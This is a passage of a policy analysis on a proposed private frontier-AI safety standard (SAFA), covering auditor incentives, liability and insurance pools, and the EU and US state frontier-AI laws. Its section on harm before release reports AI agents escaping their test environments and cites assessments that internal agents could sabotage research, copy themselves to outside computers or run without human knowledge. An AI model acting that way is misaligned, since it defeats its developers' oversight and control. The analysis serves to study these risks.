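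In every market for outside audits that Duflo and her co-authors knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. SAFA reportedly plans to certify independent auditors, but Gujarat already certified auditors under its old system. Certification shows that auditors can do the work, and the Gujarat auditors could measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to.

Copying the new system would be harder for AI than for factories. Competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while chemists testing the same pipe should get similar readings. Qualified evaluators are also scarce and need months to learn how a developer works, so each random assignment would have to last longer than a year. But a central fund would be easy to set up, since three rich companies could pay into it. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests on the same version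 of a model and publish any large disagreement.

### Escape clauses, vague thresholds and arguments against a law

Members can weaken a standard without breaking it if the standard itself allows this. For example, SAFA's shared standard could, like OpenAI's own framework, let developers relax their requirements after a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

The clause could help between members. If a developer knows its rivals will stop waiting as soon as it does, it can't expect to keep $2.5 billion of their business for long. Its gain from breaking the agreement shrinks, and so does *C*.

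A clause that also covers outsiders has the opposite effect. Meta's conduct could release the members from their duties even though Meta had promised nothing itself. The more companies the clause covers, the more likely one of them is to trigger it. If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27%. With five companies it is 41%. The members would also be judging their rivals' safeguards from outside, when they had strong reason to assume those safeguards were inadequate.

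Developers who write a standard could limit the damage by asking someone independent to confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and unprotected. They could also suspend only the requirement that the rival's release had made pointless, and only for a few months.

Vague thresholds make breaches harder to prove. A standard might forbid the release of a model that gives "significant" help to someone making a pathogen. Auditors with complete access to the model and its test results might still be unable to establish that the developer broke the rule. In the earlier example, suppose auditors have a 90% chance of finding the relevant facts but only a 50% chance of then agreeing that they amount to a breach. The overall chance of detection is then 45%, and the expected cost of a breach falls to $1.1 billion.

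Exact thresholds give companies a reason to produce results slightly under the limit, as with the Gujarat readings just below 150 milligrams. AI developers might do this without lying, by choosing which version of a test to run or how many attempts to allow the model. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to repeat the test. Officials and developers may sometimes have good reason to prefer a vague threshold, because nobody yet knows which number separates a safe model from a dangerous one. The standard should then at least name the person who decides whether a model has crossed it.

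A standard can also weaken after legislators decide that it makes regulation unnecessary. Suppose the standard reduces *q*, the rise in the chance of regulation after a breach, from 0.2 to 0.05. Even at 90% detection, the expected cost of a breach drops from $2.25 billion to $0.9 billion, well below the $2 billion cost of complying, so members no longer have enough reason to comply.

The standard could instead raise *q*, because legislators might be angrier about a broken promise than about a risk that nobody had promised to control. This is more likely if they have a bill ready and the breach becomes public quickly, and less likely if a statute requires them or an agency to prove that the private standard has failed, as American consumer law does.

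### The frontier market in late 2026

SAFA's founders were in a mostly unfavourable position in early December 2026, though some of the gaps reflect how little anyone had published about SAFA.

| What weakens a standard | The founders' position |
|---|---|
| Outsiders seldom discover a breach | Evaluators work inside OpenAI, with limits on what they can read and whom they can speak to; Australia learned of a June intrusion in September |
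| Companies choose and pay their auditors | Each signatory of the White House accord hires its own; SAFA's rule is unknown |
| A breach costs little | No penalty reported |
| The threat of law is weak | Slow progress in Washington, more serious plans abroad |
| The most reluctant member sets the level | Voting rule unknown |
| Companies outside the standard gain from a delay | Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |
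| Duties lapse when competitors misbehave | Such clauses already exist in the founders' own frameworks |
| Thresholds are vague | No text published |

The threat of law is the hardest of these to judge. In September, 李 reported that Congress was moving slowly before the midterm elections and that the White House was not pushing for new AI regulation. The White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. This could be read as a threat to step in if they failed, but officials gave no deadline and didn't say what they would do.

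The threat may have grown since then, because Democrats take over in Congress in January and Australia has announced plans for mandatory rules. But the president has so far preferred voluntary accords, and any federal bill would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. The founders may not fear federal supervision either, since Stan reported that they had wanted it first.

Developers probably lose a lot by complying with a standard, and how much they lose will vary a great deal from one release to the next. A developer with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting a month, but one whose competitor released a better model last week may lose many of its customers. Average compliance is therefore misleading, because a standard that members follow in nine releases out of ten may fail in the tenth, when the pressure to release is greatest.

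On this evidence, SAFA's members would probably keep to requirements that are easy to meet, such as a common format for incident reports or a shared method for testing hacking ability. They might also accept a delay of a week or two, especially if the danger was obvious and their own staff were worried. A developer that was falling behind would be much less likely to keep to a delay of several months. Its managers would know that SAFA had no reported power to fine them, that Meta was free to release in the meantime, and that Congress might do nothing even if a breach became public.

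## What changes when the harm could be catastrophic?

A developer tempted to skip a safety delay weighs the sales it would lose by waiting against what a breach would cost it. If the possible harm is large enough, most of that harm is left out of the calculation, because no company can pay more than it owns. Catastrophic risk also makes gaps in coverage more dangerous and a good safety record less informative. Some of the danger arises before a model goes on sale. The examples below use illustrative probabilities and costs, not estimates.

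### A company cannot lose more than it is worth

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages a court awards against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000, since he would lose everything he has either way. Likewise, an electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

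In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L

Here *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the harm. A company that has to pay for every accident it causes, but has assets *y* smaller than *L*, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore spends too little on safety.

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 trillion of harm. Harm on that scale is conceivable. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, so halving the probability is worth $10 billion a year to society. But the company can lose only $1 trillion, so halving the probability saves it $0.5 billion a year in expected losses. It would refuse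 a safety measure that halved the probability for $2 billion a year, even though society would gain five times that amount.

This gap doesn't affect cheap measures. A company that cares only about money would still pay for any measure that halved the risk for less than $0.5 billion a year, and a lot of safety work costs less than that.

The gap is also smaller under negligence law, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful company avoids liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. In the example, the company's expected liability without the safety measure is $1 billion a year, so it would spend up to that much on a measure that courts considered reasonable. That is twice as much as under strict liability, which applies whether or not the company was careful, but only a tenth of what the measure is worth to society.

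To decide a negligence claim, courts must also determine what reasonable care required. They often look at industry practice, so a SAFA standard could influence their decision. If the standard were weak, a developer might comply at little expense and then argue that it owed the victims nothing.

In a one-page case for a model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) prefers strict liability because victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish who is liable. Strict liability would help victims win their cases, but it wouldn't increase the company's ability to pay damages.

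### Insurance and the nuclear pool

Insurance could make more money available to pay for harm, and an insurer might insist on better safety. Shavell found that compulsory insurance leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and adjust their prices. If insurers can't observe it, companies may take less care than they would without insurance, because they no longer risk their own assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell added that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets, which in AI would mostly be start-ups.

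Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, which is 0.1% of the $20 trillion harm in the example. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would gain only $10 million a year from halving a 0.1% annual risk, which would pay for some inspectors but not for a major safety programme.

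Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and he doesn't expect insurers to do much about the limited assets of the largest developers. He hopes they could correct other problems, such as founders' overconfidence and the lack of spending on safety research that benefits every developer. He thinks this would require a law making major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that expects to owe nothing has little reason to insure itself.

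Nuclear power has a scheme that combines compulsory insurance with a pool. Congress created it in 1957, partly because reactor owners wanted a limit on what they could owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how it works:

- Each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance.
- If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened.
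- The two layers provide about $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge on the contributions can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
- After a severe release of radiation, the owners must give up most of their legal defences.
- Congress decides whether to pay for any damage above the limit.

No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for all the money. The limit could also be too low. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused the public more than $90 billion in damage, according to media reports. The limit for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy, while supporters say the scheme pays victims more reliably than ordinary lawsuits would.

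Trout proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, whether or not they had been careless, up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves. They would have to carry insurance to cover the difference.

### What a pool of three AI companies would mend

Friedman would require AI companies to jointly cover any damages that the company responsible for a catastrophe couldn't pay. Each would contribute according to how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The responsible company would normally have to exhaust its own assets first, so that it couldn't be careless at the others' expense.

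If three companies like the one in the example formed a pool, they could pay $3 trillion together, and victims would recover 15% of their losses instead of 5%. A company that halves its own risk would still save itself only $0.5 billion a year, but it would also save each of the other two $0.5 billion. The three together would therefore be willing to pay up to $1.5 billion a year for the measure, and each would have a good reason to inspect the others. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and safety practices, and suggests an antitrust exemption to make clear that they may.

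The pool would still leave $17 trillion of the harm uncovered, and the companies would ignore $8.5 billion of the $10 billion yearly benefit when making decisions. The pool might also hold much less than $3 trillion when victims needed the money, because a catastrophe at one AI company could destroy the value of the others. The nuclear scheme spreads the cost of an accident over 95 reactors and charges a modest amount for each. In an AI pool with three members, one company's mistake could bankrupt them all, and Friedman acknowledges that the pool might ruin a company whose safety research the world needs.

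A government could close the rest of the gap if it knew the risk. Trout suggests that it could charge developers for the disasters that no insurer will cover. In the example, the company has $1 trillion of its own at stake, so a fair charge for the other $19 trillion would be $19 billion a year. Halving the risk would cut that charge by $9.5 billion and the company's own expected losses by $0.5 billion, which together equal the benefit to society. But someone would have to establish that the risk had fallen from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is very hard.

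Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by requiring the safety measure directly. Shavell thought this would help with companies that couldn't pay for the harm they caused, if the regulator knew what to require. But the requirement wouldn't make companies pay for the remaining risk. After halving its risk, the company in the example would still impose $10 billion of expected harm a year and expect to pay only $0.5 billion, so it might carry on with a project worth less than the harm.

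### Developers outside the standard

If five developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk would be about 0.5%. If three of them adopted a standard that cut their risk by 90%, the total would fall to 0.23%, a reduction of 54%. The two that didn't adopt it would account for almost nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

| Developers following the standard | Cut in each one's risk | Total yearly risk | Reduction in total |
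|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 90% | 0.23% | 54% |
| Three | 100% | 0.20% | 60% |
| Four | 90% | 0.14% | 72% |
| Five | 70% | 0.15% | 70% |
| Five | 90% | 0.05% | 90% |

A mediocre standard that covered all five developers would do more good than a perfect one that covered three. Once a standard is reasonably good, recruiting another developer helps more than tightening the requirements for existing members. SAFA would find recruiting difficult if, as expected, Meta and many open-model developers are outside its first round.

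A 54% reduction would still be a great achievement, and the true figure could be higher. The leading developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so they may account for most of the risk. If the three members accounted for 0.15% each and the other two for 0.025% each, the standard would cut the total by 81%. But the outsiders might be less careful, or customers might move to them while the members delayed their releases. If the outsiders in the first example responded to the standard by taking more risks, and the danger from each rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, the reduction would shrink from 54% to 34%.

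These calculations also assume that the harm comes from accidents, where each developer adds its own share of the risk. Someone planning an attack can choose which model to use. If three models refuse to help and a fourth is equally capable but has no safeguards, the attacker will use the fourth, just as a buyer of dangerous DNA could order from a company outside the synthesis consortium. The standard might then prevent very few attacks, although it would still delay them if its members' models were more capable than the others.

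Problems with open models are harder to fix after release because the developer can't monitor how people use the model or recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. A standard therefore has to prevent developers from releasing dangerous open models. A single capable developer in any country can make such a model available everywhere.

A national law would cover more companies but wouldn't solve this problem. An American law could bind Meta without its consent and stop a Chinese developer from selling an unsafe model to American customers, but it couldn't easily stop that developer from publishing the model at home. If the law covered four of the five developers and cut their risk by 90%, the total risk would fall by 72%, and reducing the rest would depend on other governments. A private body could in principle enroll the foreign developer when governments can't agree, but only if the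 developer wanted to join.

### Thirty years without a disaster

If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. So a standard could leave an intolerable danger in place for 30 years without a catastrophe happening.

Suppose people want to know whether a standard has reduced the yearly risk to 0.1% or left it at 1%. At 0.1%, the chance of 30 clean years is 97%. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would end up only 57% confident in the lower figure. If the yearly risk were 1%, it would take about 300 years for the chance of a clean record to fall below 5%, the usual statistical threshold. Hassabis wants to revise the tests every few months, so even a 30-year record would cover dozens of versions of the standard.

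Since 1957, no American nuclear accident has done enough damage to use up the first layer of the nuclear scheme's insurance. The largest claims, after Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million. Fukushima did about 180 times as much damage as $500 million of cover would pay for, so someone looking only at the American payments could have underestimated how much cover was needed.

A clean record can't show that a law works either, so laws and private standards both need other evidence. The most promising source is near misses, which happen more often than disasters. The nuclear industry counts automatic emergency shutdowns for this reason. For AI, the equivalent might be the number of times an agent leaves its test environment, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

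Suppose one such escape in 500 would lead to a catastrophe. Five escapes a year would then carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. If a standard reduced escapes to one a year, an honest count over three years would show about 3 instead of 15. If the standard had made no difference, the chance of seeing so few would be about one in 5,000. Three years of incident reports could therefore be enough to detect the improvement, but 30 years without a catastrophe would not be.

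The figure of one in 500 is the weak point, because nobody knows how often an escape would become a catastrophe. With newer models, a larger share of escapes might become catastrophes even as the number of escapes fell. Counting escapes also doesn't measure other dangers, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. The recorded number would also fall if companies stopped looking for escapes or defined them more narrowly.

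SAFA's planned norms for incident reports could help with the definitions, and a common format would let people compare developers. But someone outside the companies would have to check that the reports were complete. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no mechanism for independent verification in the California and New York laws either, although both require companies to report serious incidents.

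Insurers face the same lack of evidence. Reddy points out in a newsletter that nuclear insurers could study fairly stable reactor designs and earlier incidents, while AI systems change quickly and have no history of catastrophes that insurers could use to calculate a price.

### Harm before release

Safety tests for cars and toys take place before sale because customers bear most of the risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, argues that testing an AI model just before release comes too late for several dangers. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and employees can misuse it in secret. An AI agent working inside the company might also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

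Taking an AI model out of use also helps less than it would with other products. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its own staff from using it, but thieves can still steal the stored weights. METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need tight security long before anyone uses them.

Models often have fewer safeguards inside the company that develops them than outside it. According to Kwon and Casper, researchers may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let models change code or start training other models. A model can also call on several others, so no single test covers the whole system. Outsiders see very little of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the subject, acknowledges a significant gap in knowledge about how companies use their own models.

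There is now better evidence that the danger is practical. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without humans knowing.

A condition for release can reduce the total risk much less than it seems to if staff continue to use the model while customers wait. Suppose a model poses a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, half from internal use and half from use after release. A test that removes 90% of the risk after release reduces the total by only 45%. If staff would normally use the model for four months before release and the test adds two more, the internal risk rises by half, assuming it grows in proportion to time. The total then falls by only 20%.

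Private standards have some advantages here. Developers can let outsiders watch training without waiting for a legislature to define the word "deployment", as OpenAI began to do with its embedded evaluators. They also have their own reasons to prevent theft and sabotage, which would hurt them first. Laws have sometimes failed to cover internal use. Kwon and Casper report that a federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have enforced its requirements only when a developer released a model externally.

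But a developer can easily break a private promise when nobody outside the company can see. Customers can't leave over an incident they never hear about, courts can't judge a case that no victim brings, and penalties deter less when detection is unlikely. The developer's own rules may also not fully cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models and only "in some cases" to those the company uses internally, where they might get around human oversight. In other dangerous industries, regulators oversee what companies do internally. Kwon and Casper note that the nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants and that drug companies must show the Food and Drug Administration their plans before testing begins.

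### Speed, secrecy and the risk of a wrong law

Some people think that catastrophic risks make private standards more attractive, because a slow or mistaken law could itself be dangerous. AI develops faster than regulation, which Friedman calls a "pacing problem". By the time officials understand a system, a newer one may have replaced it. The companies know more than officials, have more money and can respond immediately.

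If attackers found a new way around safeguards every six months, a private body that took a month to update its test would be out of date one-sixth of the time, while an agency that needed a year would always be out of date. This is a serious argument for letting technical experts write the tests. It is a weaker argument for letting companies decide how safe they have to be, because a private body could loosen its standard just as quickly.

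Some safety tests also need to stay secret. A detailed test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon might teach readers how to make one, so the public can't examine it like an ordinary regulation. Developers could exchange such material privately and warn each other before publishing anything. However, governments have long experience of keeping weapons research secret, and Hassabis's original plan gave federal agencies and national laboratories a part in the most sensitive tests. Secrecy limits what the public can see under either system, but the tests can be kept secret without letting the companies judge themselves.

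A law could also lock in a bad method. Friedman's example is a rule that requires audits only for models above a certain size. If developers learned to build smaller models with the same dangerous abilities, the rule would miss them, and companies might design models to stay below the limit. This is a good reason for legislators to avoid naming a particular technique, but they can still require companies to control a danger and leave the tests to an agency. The mandatory rules that OpenAI has requested would take roughly this form. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for rules based on what models can do and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts.

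Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies certify developers, with government authorisation and oversight. Participation would be voluntary, but it would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which might persuade more of them to join. But liability already gives developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and this protection would weaken that incentive further, so the certifier would have to be strict enough to compensate.

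### If the danger is overstated

All of this matters much less if Huang is right that warnings of catastrophe have no scientific basis. Trout takes the danger seriously but acknowledges that experts disagree about it. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing an event on the scale of extinction. This shows the fear is common among specialists, but it measures their opinions, not the risk. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer.

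The disagreement affects how much to spend on safety. A measure that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk of $20 trillion of harm is worthwhile if the original risk is above one in 5,000 a year. If the risk is one in a million, the measure would be worth only $10 million a year. Someone confident that the risk is that low should oppose a rule or a private standard that expensive, though a voluntary standard would be easier to drop if the fears proved wrong. But years without a catastrophe couldn't settle the argument, since they would be likely at either level of risk.

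According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg's alternative to a central body is for each company to answer for its own products. That could work well for ordinary failures, when a company can compensate its customers and has a reputation to protect. But a company worth $1 trillion that causes $20 trillion of harm can pay for at most a twentieth of it.

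## What do the mandatory rules require, and how far do they rest on the developers' own documents?

No company could pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so governments have a reason to require safety measures beforehand. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers, and Australia plans one. These laws are mandatory but still depend on the developers. In the three American states, each developer writes the safety rules that the state requires it to follow.

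### The laws and who they cover

Most of these laws identify frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train them. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
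| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | State officials, no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, no compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
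| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | An auditor the developer hires, and state officials | Same as New York | Registration in 2027, framework and audit in 2028 |
| Australia's plan | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | Security, risk management, independent evaluation, rapid incident reports, published frameworks | A new regulator, with the Australian AI Safety Institute | "Significant", amount not set | Not set |

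In early December 2026, only the European and Californian rules were in force. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three state laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models operate nationwide.

### What California makes a developer write

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. According to *California SB 53* (2025), the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds if one could, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the dangers of using its own models internally.

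A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. So the law covers some of the danger that arises before release.

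But the law mostly specifies which subjects the framework must cover and lets the developer decide what to say about them. For example, the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks, but a developer could probably comply by writing that it relies on its own staff. Legislators knew they were asking for little. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

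California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, publishes no framework, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about its compliance. A company with $40 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. In the earlier example, the penalty had to exceed $2.5 billion, or 2,500 times California's maximum, to deter a developer from skipping a month of safety work. The attorney general might count one episode as several violations, but not as thousands. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

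### Why a strict framework is a legal risk

Suppose two developers use the same test of how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen. One promises to withhold any model that at least doubles the novice's chance of success, and the other sets its limit at ten times. Each then releases a model that triples the chance. The first developer has broken its framework and owes a penalty, while the second has obeyed the law even though its model is just as dangerous.

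A law that punishes only broken promises therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less. This incentive is weak while the fines are small. If California raised the fines without setting a minimum for the thresholds, careful developers would have more reason to weaken their frameworks.

Developers can also change their frameworks. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Anthropic could therefore remove its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, without anyone's permission. Read literally, the law would let a developer loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change several weeks later.

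The state laws therefore fail one of the six requirements for a substitute, which is that the companies bound by a standard can't loosen it on their own. A developer can't abolish its framework, and outsiders can read and criticise each new version, but the developer still decides how strict it is. This is easy to miss when SAFA is compared with "mandatory rules" in general. A good SAFA standard could require a higher level of safety than California now does.

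California's law might give such a standard legal force. One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If OpenAI wrote SAFA's requirements into its published framework, the attorney general could penalise OpenAI for breaking them. But OpenAI could later remove them, so California could enforce the standard only for as long as the company accepted it.

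### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's legislature approved a stricter law in 2025 than the one the state ended up with. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the policy firm MultiState. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that she had already agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it into line with California's law.

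The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops this prohibition, the only rule that would have kept a dangerous model off the market. Hochul had a point, because the meaning of "unreasonable risk" is very open to dispute, but lawmakers could have defined the term or had an agency define it.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required by New York and California as identical. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" them. New York's wording could help its attorney general challenge an empty document.

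New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. The office can require more reporting, for instance after an incident, but it isn't clear that it could set a minimum level of safety. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than a safety licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

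Illinois has gone further on checking. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including anything the developer has redacted from its public documents. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no other American AI law requires an outside audit.

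The audit covers compliance with the law, including the developer's own framework, and the quality of its internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the framework is strict enough, so an honest auditor could report that the developer in the earlier example had fully complied with its tenfold threshold.

The developer also chooses the auditor. A ban on tying the auditor's pay to the results doesn't stop the developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year, which was part of the problem with factory audits in Gujarat. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the report, so they might not see the evidence behind an auditor's worst findings.

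Companies had some influence over this law too. The local radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, the state's emergency agency and a group called Secure AI. The amendments clarified what auditors must be qualified to do and how they must protect trade secrets, which may have improved the law. Legislators also delayed the framework and audit duties until 2028, but the Act still takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments and the votes on them are public, unlike a private consortium's drafts.

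### What the European Code adds

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer could follow its own safety framework exactly and still break this law if its measures were inadequate.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice requires signatories to examine four dangers in every such model: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Independent evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The first report of a serious incident is due within two to fifteen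 days, depending on the harm.

Signatories still write their own frameworks and set the levels at which they consider a risk unacceptable. But they must give the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which can disagree with them. Europe therefore relies on officials' judgement, whereas the American states rely on public disclosure, and neither has set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

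The penalties are also much heavier. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. Such a company could expect to lose money by skipping $500 million of safety work if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum exceeded about 42%. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can also demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how strict it will be. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

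### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's list of the Code's signatories includes all three founders of SAFA, along with Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of the Code. TechInformed reported that Meta considered the Code too restrictive and thought it would set Europe "down the wrong path", while xAI complained of "overreach" in the rest of the Code. It also reported that no Chinese company had signed.

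A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers outside the Code must demonstrate their compliance by other means. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) says these developers give up legal certainty, since officials might reject their chosen method. By contrast, Meta would have no obligations to SAFA if it stayed out.

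This combination of a voluntary text and a compulsory duty is probably the best feature of the European system, but the reward for signing could weaken it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Smaller fines for good conduct are reasonable, but less scrutiny would make it harder to catch a company that signed the Code and then ignored it. The American environmental programme that rewarded members with less frequent reporting had the same weakness.

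### Is the law too slow?

The AI Act is the best evidence for the complaint that legislation can't keep up. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models later. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission could not enforce those rules for another two years. Developers released several generations of models in the more than five years between the first draft and the first possible fine.

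The later delays are weaker evidence against the law, because two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, caused part of them. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, depend on technical standards from these bodies. The standards were late, and the European Commission proposed to link the start of these duties to the availability of standards or other help with compliance.

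EU legislators chose fixed dates instead. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists them as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act names as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so companies gained 16 months in the first case and 12 in the second.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing products, so governments share the responsibility. The EU delayed its law partly because it was waiting for private bodies to write standards, and a legislature that relied on SAFA to fill in its rules could face the same delay.

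The postponement didn't affect frontier models, because the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply, as the law firm Steptoe confirms. The independent experts writing the Code had also missed their deadline, but only by about ten weeks. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the text was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. That was about ten months after the Commission appointed the experts and three weeks before the duties began.

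American states have moved faster. California turned SB 53 from a proposal into law in just under nine months, although its earlier attempt had ended in a veto. Illinois was quicker still. On 11 May 2026 a senator filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced the entire text of an older bill with rules for frontier AI. Both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May, 18 days later. The Senate vote was 52 to 5 and the House vote 110 to none, according to LegiScan's record of the bill's progress, *IL SB0315* (2026).

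Illinois legislators could pass the law in 18 days partly because they borrowed much of its text from California. But the framework and audit duties won't apply until 19 months after the vote, and the law does nothing about a model released before it takes effect.

Private standards vary just as much in how quickly they appear. Nuclear operators founded their institute within nine months of Three Mile Island. The chemical industry took several years after Bhopal to adopt Responsible Care, and did not require outside certification of every participant until 2005. Frontier developers published their first safety frameworks in 2023, well before any law required them, which counts in favour of private action. But SAFA had published no standard by early December 2026, almost three months after OpenAI confirmed the plan. A small group of companies can move quickly when its members agree, but it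 will take longer if it has to satisfy outsiders.

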